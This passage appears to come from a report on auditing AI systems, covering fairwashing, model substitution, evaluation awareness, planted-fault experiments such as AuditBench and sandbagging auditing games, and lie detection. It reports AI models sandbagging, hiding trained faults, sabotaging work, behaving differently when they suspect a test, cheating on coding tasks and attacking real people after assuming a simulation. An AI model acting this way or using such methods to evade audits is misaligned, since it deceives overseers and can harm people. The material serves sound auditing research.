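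Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare a company that explains its decisions remotely to a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who turns a guest away because of his race can blame the guest's shoes, and the guest cannot disprove it. They show that such a lie can never be detected from a single explanation. Detecting it requires finding a contradiction between explanations given to different people, which can take a great many comparisons.

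Companies can also mislead auditors by choosing what evidence they see. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a biased sample can fool auditors when a company is allowed to publish its own dataset as proof of fairness. Larch's testers produced a similar effect, perhaps unintentionally, when they set aside 300 ambiguous requests.

To make audits resistant to manipulation, Yan and Zhang (2022) propose asking questions whose answers restrict what the company can do afterwards. Suppose a hospital buys a simple program that scores each referral from 0 to 100 and marks everything above a fixed cut-off as urgent. The auditor wants to know whether it marks men's referrals as urgent more often than women's. The auditor asks about a score of 50, then about 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the remaining range instead of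 picking referrals at random. Seven questions are enough to find the cut-off to the nearest whole number. The auditor can then calculate the gap between men and women from the patients' scores. The company can't switch to a cut-off that would noticeably change the gap without contradicting an answer it has already given.

Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if every model consistent with the recorded answers would give nearly the same result. An auditor can get such an estimate when the possible models are few and simple. A large neural network is so flexible that its answers to the audited questions hardly restrict its answers to any others. Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a company's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling, unless the auditor can assume something more about the model. Without such an assumption, the auditor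 of a large model is left with the 3/n bound from random sampling.

These methods have a more basic gap. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) points out that they assume the model answers consistently, which avoids the problem of manipulation instead of solving it. The cut-off example no longer works if the company runs one program for the auditor and another for the hospital.

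Private information gives the auditor some protection. Suppose the hospital has a confidential record of which past referrals proved urgent. A company that adjusts its answers to look fair during the audit will probably get some of these cases wrong, and the auditor can notice that the program has become oddly inaccurate. The record must stay private because a company that had seen it could adjust its answers to match. Such records are often incomplete or mistaken, and *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* tries to work with less reliable ones. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes the field as an arms race between faking compliance and detecting it, and *Robust ML Auditing* treats audits that can resist advanced manipulation as an unsolved problem.

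### Checking that the audited system is the deployed one

The simplest countermeasure is to test without warning. The auditor opens ordinary accounts, sends requests that resemble those of other customers, and compares the answers with those from the official audit. Suppose the official audit finds no failures in 3,000 requests, while 3,000 requests of the same kinds from ordinary accounts produce 15. If both sets of requests reached the same system, the probability that all 15 failures would fall on the ordinary accounts by chance is about 1 in 33,000.

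Unannounced tests work only for products already on sale, and they give the auditor only black-box access. They also depend on the auditor looking like an ordinary user. Questions from a published test are easy to recognise, and a question about growing a dangerous pathogen looks unusual no matter who asks it. The developer may also suspend the auditor's accounts.

The auditor can instead test statistically whether two services run the same model. Most research on such tests concerns companies that rent out open-weight models, where customers may pay for a large model and receive a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and note that it can be innocent, for example when a busy provider sends requests to a less loaded version.

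The hardest cases for Cai and colleagues were compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely and cost less to run. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that could tell different models apart by their writing with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues gave such classifiers text from a model and its compressed copy, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Standard exams did little better. One large model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Asking a model to identify itself sometimes revealed its family, but almost never its size or whether it was compressed.

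Another test checks whether two sets of answers come from the same source. It measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets, then repeatedly shuffles the answers into new sets to see how large a difference chance would produce. The test had some success with the larger models when every answer came from the compressed copy. When only 20% did, it flagged the provider no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

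Partial substitution is hard to detect because the average difference between the two services shrinks in proportion to ρ, the fraction of answers the substitute writes. The number of answers needed to detect the substitute therefore grows roughly as 1/ρ². Finding a substitute that handles 5% of requests takes about 400 times as many answers as finding one that handles them all.

Newer tests use the answers more efficiently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, collects many answers to each request, and checks where the provider's answer ranks among them on a numerical score. If the provider is running the same model, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks suggest a substitute. The test doesn't need specially built requests, which a dishonest provider might recognise,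 and it detected partial substitution better than earlier tests did.

A difference between two services doesn't prove dishonesty. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that an honest provider may use its own standing instructions or settings for how random its answers are, usually without documenting them. A test that compares the provider with a single reference copy can wrongly flag these choices as substitution. Word probabilities reveal more than text does, but Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities also varied with the software and hardware. Even with the randomness switched off, none of 100 answers from the commercial services exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

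For a closed model such as Claude, the auditor has no trusted copy and can only compare the version supplied for the audit with the one on sale. The developer controls both, so if it recognises the comparison requests, it can answer them all from the same model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how well auditors detect swapped answers at different levels of access. A later section covers the results.

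Cryptography offers firmer evidence. At the time of the audit, the developer can publish a commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can feasibly construct another model with the same fingerprint, even one that differs by a single weight. The commitment fixes which model the auditor examined, but doesn't show that the same model is answering customers.

That requires a proof, for each answer, that the computer calculated it from the committed weights. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights, but producing one for a large model takes an enormous amount of extra computing. The secure enclaves described earlier need less. The chip certifies which software and weights it is running, and the customer compares the certificate with the published fingerprint. Cai and colleagues measured how much an enclave slowed a small model on a single chip.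 With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the text produced per second by less than 3%, although the first word took 16% longer to arrive.

The cost looks manageable, but developers have to agree to use enclaves, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The fingerprint must also cover the filters and standing instructions, because changing those can change the product's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. The developer needs a new fingerprint, and perhaps a new audit, after every update. Above all, these methods prove only that the system customers use is identical to the one the auditor tested, including any faults the auditor missed.

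### Models that recognise a test

Even if the auditor tests exactly the same model that customers use, the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

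This weakens the inference from tests to use in the same way as the missing snow. The condition that matters is now the absence of any suspicion, which is rare in tests and probably common in real conversations. If s is the share of real conversations that the model takes for tests, then

failure rate in use = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

When s is small, the overall failure rate in real use depends almost entirely on the second rate, but most of the auditor's evidence concerns the first. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but suspects a test in 96% of them. Only the other 120 show how it behaves without suspicion, so the upper limit on the second rate is 2.5%, instead of the 0.1% that all 3,000 would give. If s is close to zero at the service with 100 million conversations a day, the test results would be compatible with up to 2.5 million failures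 a day instead of 100,000.

This calculation may overstate the problem, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or act on the possibility. It may also understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes a model's awareness of a test from whether its behaviour stays the same regardless, which matters more to an auditor. Anthropic used white-box tools to look for awareness in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. It judged that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

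In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

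OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models behave better outside the laboratory, and the comparison depends on the real situations being truly similar. Still, the result means that auditors can't assume every test makes the model look better than it is and lower the score to compensate. They would need to know how each model interpreted the test. Correcting the score is even harder if a model deliberately performs below its ability, which a later section on planted faults covers.

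A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results much more than bad ones, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage. During a security test by the UK institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

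Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising the test. Both explanations predict the same good result, so repeating the test can't show which is right.

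More realistic tests would help, as long as the models don't also become better at recognising them. Developers also study real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's models during training and deployment as well as running fixed tests. A random sample of ordinary conversations contains no test for the model to recognise, and the 3/n limit applies again if the reviewers can spot failures. But no such conversations exist before a model's release, and afterwards the developer holds the records. An outside auditor would need access to them and a way to check that nobody had withheld any.

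## Experiments in which auditors search for planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults Larch's assistant has, so nobody can say how good the audit was. The auditor found the memorised letters but could have missed three other faults. All audits of real models have this problem, since a list of what auditors found can't show how much they missed.

Researchers can measure how well auditors find faults by planting the faults themselves. They train a hidden behaviour into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and compare the auditors' answer with the behaviour they planted. A planted fault that the auditors miss is a false negative. If the researchers also include sound models, they can count false positives, which are sound models that the auditors flag as faulty.

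Anyone who relies on an audit needs to know both how often the auditor catches faulty models and how often it flags sound ones. Suppose 5 of 100 models are faulty, and an auditor catches 80% of faulty models but also flags 20% of sound ones. The auditor will flag 4 faulty models and 19 sound ones, so a flag is right only about one time in six. A pass is more reliable, because only 1 of the 77 models that pass is faulty. Passing therefore reduces the chance of a fault from 5% to 1.3%. If the auditor flagged only 2% of sound models, about two flags in three would be right.

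### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They planted each behaviour in four copies, for a total of 56 models. Half the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every copy not to admit the behaviour when asked, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

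Some of the planted behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. One is giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third is hard-coding the answers the tests expect when a programming task is impossible, then presenting the result as a complete solution.

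The auditor was also an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model as a person would, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. After writing roughly 19,000 words, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target model, so the score for each configuration comes from 896 runs.

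The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied openings, the target model continued each one as plain text outside the format of a conversation, and the investigator read the results. Two other tools worked in similar batches. One made the target write the user's messages instead of its own and succeeded in 53.2% of runs. The other forced the target's answers to begin with chosen words and succeeded in 51.6%.

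The variety of inputs mattered more than the technique. When the investigator had the same three techniques but had to write every input itself, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat.

Tools that read or alter the model's activations had mixed results. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against admissions, the five white-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points compared with chat alone. With one tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, the success rate across all models fell to 22.3%.

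A white-box tool helped the investigator find one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation that the model expresses only when someone brings up specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs on one of the document-trained copies. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into components that researchers can label, showed components related to AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator then asked about AI policy and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. But two of the black-box batch tools helped it find the behaviour in 15 of 16.

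Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. No tool beat chat on these models by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group of models a commercial model with a real fault would most resemble, so the 58.0% average is a poor forecast of how the same tool would do on one.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem against the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient, because the best "black-box" tools need more access than a public chat window offers. The auditor must control the raw text that reaches the model, including the hidden marks that show who is speaking, which a chat window adds automatically. An outsider with an ordinary account would have been limited to the method that scored 35.5%.

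The scoring is also generous. An auditor who knew nothing and always listed the same ten common faults would sometimes be right, and a real developer who received such a list would have to work out which faults were real. All 56 models are faulty, so AuditBench can't measure false positives. The investigator's instructions also indicated that there was something to find, and a real auditor doesn't have that information.

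### Evidence that the auditor fails to use

Some of the tools produced good evidence that the investigator then failed to use well. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In the simplest case, the investigator did not use the tool at all, which happened in two-thirds of the runs where it had the text-continuation technique without the helper model.

A tool can also distract an investigator from methods that work. When the investigator received summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that stages scenarios and records how a model behaves in them, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found another, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. The honesty tool did more damage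 because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads.

Relevant evidence helps only if it leads the investigator to the right hypothesis. For the model that faked solutions to programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder showed components related to the format of programming competitions. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested whether the model was faking its solutions. Another model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this behavior, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

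A developer therefore can't make an audit rigorous just by granting access to activations. The auditor also needs the skill and time to turn a vague clue into a specific test. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable AI investigators may narrow the gap, and models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist.

### A contest over hidden ability

A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability in a test. A model that hides a dangerous ability this way could be released to the public with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether auditors would notice sandbagging.

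A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged unless the input contained a secret password, which let the red team prove that they had the ability. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not sandbag. The red team also chose the tests, which covered reasoning, programming, science, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. It could give any model odd but harmless habits: Baobab and Oak overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

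A blue team of similar size received the models and their test results without knowing which models were sandbagging, and estimated the probability that each one was. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every sound model at most 50%, and support its accusations with evidence that the referee found clear. It had 160 person-hours, about a working week for four people, to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. Then, without learning its first results, it had another 80 person-hours in which it could also retrain the models.

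| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate after 160 hours | After 80 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

After 160 hours the blue team was right only about Oak. It had wrongly flagged all three sound models and cleared Cedar, which was sandbagging, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its suspicion of Oak was partly misplaced, because its highest estimate was for a reasoning test on which Oak wasn't sandbagging. After retraining, the team was right about Cedar and Maple but had changed its mind about Oak, so it scored two out of five. It would also have scored two by flagging every model, and three by clearing every model. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the team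 probably exaggerated its percentages, but that doesn't explain why it suspected the wrong models.

Reading the transcripts led the team to miss deliberate underperformance in Cedar and suspect it in sound models. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in them. An AI tool that read the science answers of Baobab, a sound model, reported that the model might have aimed for its score of 49.9%, because it was so close to half. Yew, also sound, was a padded copy of a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference. The padding made Yew look larger, so the team expected better performance and mistook ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

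Next, the team varied the models' instructions, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a sound one. Some instructions, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped any model. Different sound models improved with different instructions, sometimes by more than Cedar did, and the team never found a principled way to tell which improvements were signs of sandbagging.

The white-box evidence was better. The team trained probes to recognise dishonesty from a model's activations, and the probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, so the team couldn't be sure what the probes were detecting and gave their results little weight. This resembles the tool-to-agent gap, except that the auditors were people and had good reasons for their doubts.

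An easier trial game suggests that the deliberate distractions mattered. In that game, the red team used simpler models and made only a token effort to win. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and flagged none of the three sound ones.

### What one correct example can do

The blue team's best method was retraining. The team took one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and fine-tuned each model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, which convinced the team that Cedar had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could do the same with the hacking exercises. When the researchers tried this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. A single example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the relevant task.

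However, sound models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the computer opponent always responded the same way, so they could learn from a single winning game. The size of an improvement also doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from retraining on the hacking exercises, but only 13 from its password.

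If an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the higher score after retraining is the relevant one, whatever the reason for the lower score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging for now, since removing it is easier than proving it. The reason for the lower score matters a great deal, however, if the auditor wants to know whether the model, or the company that trained it, is deceiving people.

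The method also has to target the right task. Training Oak on reasoning or programming did not raise its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't raise any of their scores, so an auditor who receives a helpful-only version could still underestimate what the model can do. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, may have no correct solution to train on. A model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might also resist retraining in ways that Cedar and Oak did not.

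### New tools tested on the same models

In 2026 other researchers tested new tools on these models, and the white-box tools improved. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better way to push a model's activations towards honesty. The investigator found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models with this method, and 42% to 44% without it. The original honesty tool had made the investigator worse, but the new result suggests that the problem was more with that tool's design than with white-box access in general. However, this test covered only the models that were easier to audit, on which the best black-box tool had already reached 83% to 87%.

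In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe their own faults. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small add-on that made the copies state what they had learned. An auditor can attach the add-on to a new copy and ask it about unusual behaviour. On AuditBench, the investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, but the corrected version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the lead may be negligible.

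They also applied the add-on to Cedar and Oak. It produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, against 15.8% for comparable models that weren't sandbagging. The difference is real, but an auditor with one unfamiliar model would have to decide what rate is suspicious. The add-on also failed to describe what Cedar and Oak were actually doing. On another test model, with 52 habits that all served one hidden aim, it revealed 16 of the habits but never the aim.

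The method works best for faults introduced after the version of the model that the auditor starts from. When the original model, from which the researchers made all their copies, already had the behaviour, the add-on described it in 8% to 10% of responses, compared with 22% to 26% otherwise. An auditor would therefore want an early version of the model as well as the finished one.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor retrains a small part of the model on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster than one that doesn't. Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models that differed only in whether they had a hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack got similar results from both models in each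 pair, but retraining 5% of the weights distinguished the two models in all five pairs.

The method also distinguished seven of the smaller AuditBench models from their original. The examples used in this test only resembled the planted behaviour, so the auditor's suspicion doesn't have to be exact. But the auditor still needs some suspicion, permission to fine-tune the model, and something to compare it with. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

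Another new tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates a model's activations into sentences. These sentences can contain false claims about what the model is representing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced such claims in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They tested the tool on tasks such as noticing when a model had made something up without saying so. Training improved every score at first, but longer training lowered some of the auditing scores. A developer could easily miss this decline without tests that have known answers.

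### People and AI systems as auditors

AuditBench had no human auditors, so it can't show whether a person would have made better use of the same tools. Anthropic tested a person and an AI auditor together in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They added two versions without this training and ran a lighter form of the company's usual pre-release audit on all five.

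The AI auditor staged about 2,100 scenarios and wrote a report. A researcher who normally does such audits at Anthropic then had two hours to judge the five models without being told which were sabotaging. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each of the others.

The AI auditor's summary report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had nearly always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic's earlier AI auditors also depended on a person at this stage. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that a human must review the many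 potentially concerning transcripts that a broad search produces.

Five correct answers out of five is a much better result than the blue team's, but the task was easier. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the sound models had no habits designed to look suspicious. The sample is also tiny. By the formula for clean tests in the previous section, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with missing up to 63% of them in the long run, and clearing both sound models is compatible with wrongly flagging up to 78%. Taylor and colleagues likewise decline to estimate error rates from their ten models and single blue team.

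The results of AI auditors can also vary greatly with their setup. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri with two stronger auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. The auditor staged programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and three other models scored the extent of the target's cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditor also received records of the target's behaviour on a similar published test, the average score in one pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase appeared even when the auditor received only the published test's abstract. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real software project to make the scenarios more realistic lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

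Nobody knows how often these models should cheat in such scenarios, so neither score can be treated as correct. A developer that wanted a flattering score could choose the setup that produced it, perhaps without realising. The experiment averaged only about 20 runs for each combination, and the researchers found no consistent effect for two other behaviours, so the differences may not be as large in other audits. The researchers also had to leave the AI auditor GPT-5.6 Sol out of their analysis of whether models follow harmful instructions, because OpenAI's safeguards blocked many of its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk.

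Auditors will use AI because there is too much material for people to read. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and still doubted whether it could trust the results. An investigator could test the AI readers by planting doctored transcripts among the real ones and counting how many the AI readers miss.

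### How realistic planted faults are

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually add it in a short, narrow round of training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small part of the model in ways that others can read from its activations. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out. Cedar and Oak may also have been unusually easy to restore, because a password-controlled fault is simpler than sandbagging that serves a goal.

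In other ways the experiments may be too hard. The red team could choose its tests and distractions to defeat the blue team, which reasonably imitates a dishonest developer but not an honest one whose training went wrong. Cedar and Oak had also learned to sandbag without written reasoning, whereas a model that had to work out for itself when to sandbag might do so in writing that an auditor could read.

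Even the people who plant a fault may not know everything that is wrong with the model. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts from their first round of experiments, they found that some models had a second, accidental fault of inventing the user's reply after finishing an answer. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against admissions. They traced the fault to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Until then, an investigator who correctly reported the invented replies would have scored nothing.

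Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using known faults that arose naturally. Kane and colleagues tried this with Google's open model Gemma 3, which tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation, and with Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. For the false claims about code, retraining 5% of the adjustable weights in an add-on to Qwen3.6 produced 64% of the effect of full retraining. It produced no effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model. These results show that the method can confirm a suspicion, but the researchers knew in advance what to look for, so the results don't show that an auditor would have suspected these faults.

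None of the saboteur models in Anthropic's game was trained to recognise an audit and behave well until it ended. Treutlein and colleagues list such models for future work. The success of their audit is therefore weak evidence that a similar audit would work on newer models, which often suspect they are being tested.

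## Experiments that vary the auditor's access, data and computing power

AuditBench compared tools that each had a fixed kind of access. In practice, an auditor may have to negotiate, because a developer that refuses to show a model's activations may still allow thousands more queries. Goyal and colleagues measured how well an auditor did on three audit tasks as they varied how much of the model it could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had.

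### How the experiment works

The researchers choose a task whose correct answer they know, so that they can score the auditor. They use a detector in place of a human auditor. The detector is a small neural network that receives only what the auditor would see. The researchers train it on labelled examples of the task and test it on new ones. They train a new detector for each combination of access, data and computing power.

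Goyal and colleagues varied access by starting with only the model's output, then adding the numbers behind it, such as word probabilities, and then the internal layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. They varied data by changing the number of queries, and computing power by changing the size of the detector. They ran every combination 64 times, with different random choices each time.

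Finally, they draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one curve passes through "text only, 2,000 queries" and "one internal layer, 200 queries", an auditor could accept either package. If the curve runs parallel to the data axis, extra queries don't improve the audit.

The scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might score higher. When a detector does badly without access to the model's internals, the text may lack the necessary information, or the detector may be bad at extracting it.

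### Two tasks with small classifiers

In the first task, the auditor estimates how differently a program treats two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no to a row of five numbers, one of which marks a person's group. The detector was given between 4 and 100 of a classifier's answers and estimated the gap between the two groups' shares of yes answers.

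More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the detector had at least about 10,000 weights. (An error of 0.10 means reporting a gap of 15 percentage points as 5 or 25.) A larger detector reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

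In the second task, when the auditor asks about one applicant, the developer cheats by returning the program's answer for a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision. The detector has to tell these swapped answers from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

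With only yes or no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the detector. A "yes" could belong to either applicant, and an auditor would already have to know the program to tell which was right. Access to the raw score that the program converts into yes or no raised the average AUROC by 0.08. Access to the layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, probably because it retains details about the applicant that later layers discard. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more data helped little.

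These results depend on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues picked substitutes for whom the program was roughly as confident as for the real applicant. When they instead picked the most similar applicant with the opposite decision, the program was usually close to undecided, and the raw score alone revealed the swaps almost perfectly. They did not test a developer who also forges the activations.

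In both tasks, the researchers also trained the detector on more than 1,000 similar classifiers for which they knew the right answers. Nobody can train a detector on 1,000 versions of a large commercial model, and such a model is far more complex than a classifier with five inputs. The results are therefore better evidence about what kind of information each task requires than about how many queries a real audit would need.

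### Lies told by language models

The third task used four open-weight language models and a public collection of their answers called Liars' Bench. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it normally gets right. In one lie, Llama called the capital of Kyrgyzstan a type of food. The detector received the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

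The table shows the average AUROC of the largest detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained.

| Model | 3,000 replies, text only | 3,000 replies, text and word probabilities | 100 replies, with one internal layer added | 3,000 replies, with one internal layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
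| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 replies with one internal layer (0.92) did slightly better than 3,000 replies without it (0.90), and combining the layer with 3,000 replies did best (0.98). The 0.90 result already relies on word probabilities, which a black-box auditor doesn't get. The internal layer's advantage over the extra replies comes mostly from Qwen. The two were equal on Gemma, and the extra replies did better on Mistral. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement based on tests of one model may be wrong for another.

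Almost all the benefit of internal access came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer usually added 0.01 or less. The detector received only a summary of the layer, 256 numbers per reply, whereas Llama's layers have 8,192 activations for every word or part of a word. An auditor could therefore ask for much less than full white-box access, although nobody has tested how much such a summary would reveal about a commercial model's secrets.

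Computing power seemed to matter little, since a detector 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. However, even the largest detector had only about 30,000 weights for each level of access. Its input was also little more than a count of the words in the text, so it could not check a reply against facts such as the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a language model with billions of weights can.

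In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest with separate tracks for black-box and white-box methods. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, the organisers' simple black-box judge had an average AUROC of 0.758. EleutherAI's team had a small language model answer the user's question itself, list the factual claims in the suspect model's reply, and then judge whether any of them was false or misleading. This raised the score to 0.926, and adding information from the suspect model's internals raised it to 0.945. The better method therefore improved the score by almost nine times as much as the extra access did. However, the team had tuned its entries on the contest's leaderboard, and many of the lies were false statements about the world that a well-informed reader can check.

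*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small gap in detecting AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. The best white-box detector scored 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977. The text monitors were large language models that needed orders of magnitude more computing power to run. Computing power can therefore make up for much of the missing access, but Goyal and colleagues' detectors were too small to show this.

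### Lies of a new kind

An auditor usually doesn't know in advance how a model might lie, so Goyal and colleagues took the detectors trained on instructed lies and tested them, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie. In the first, a user who announces a harmful plan asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says no. In the second, the model deliberately picks the wrong option in a similar multiple-choice question. In the third, it misdescribes its character, for instance by claiming to be selfish.

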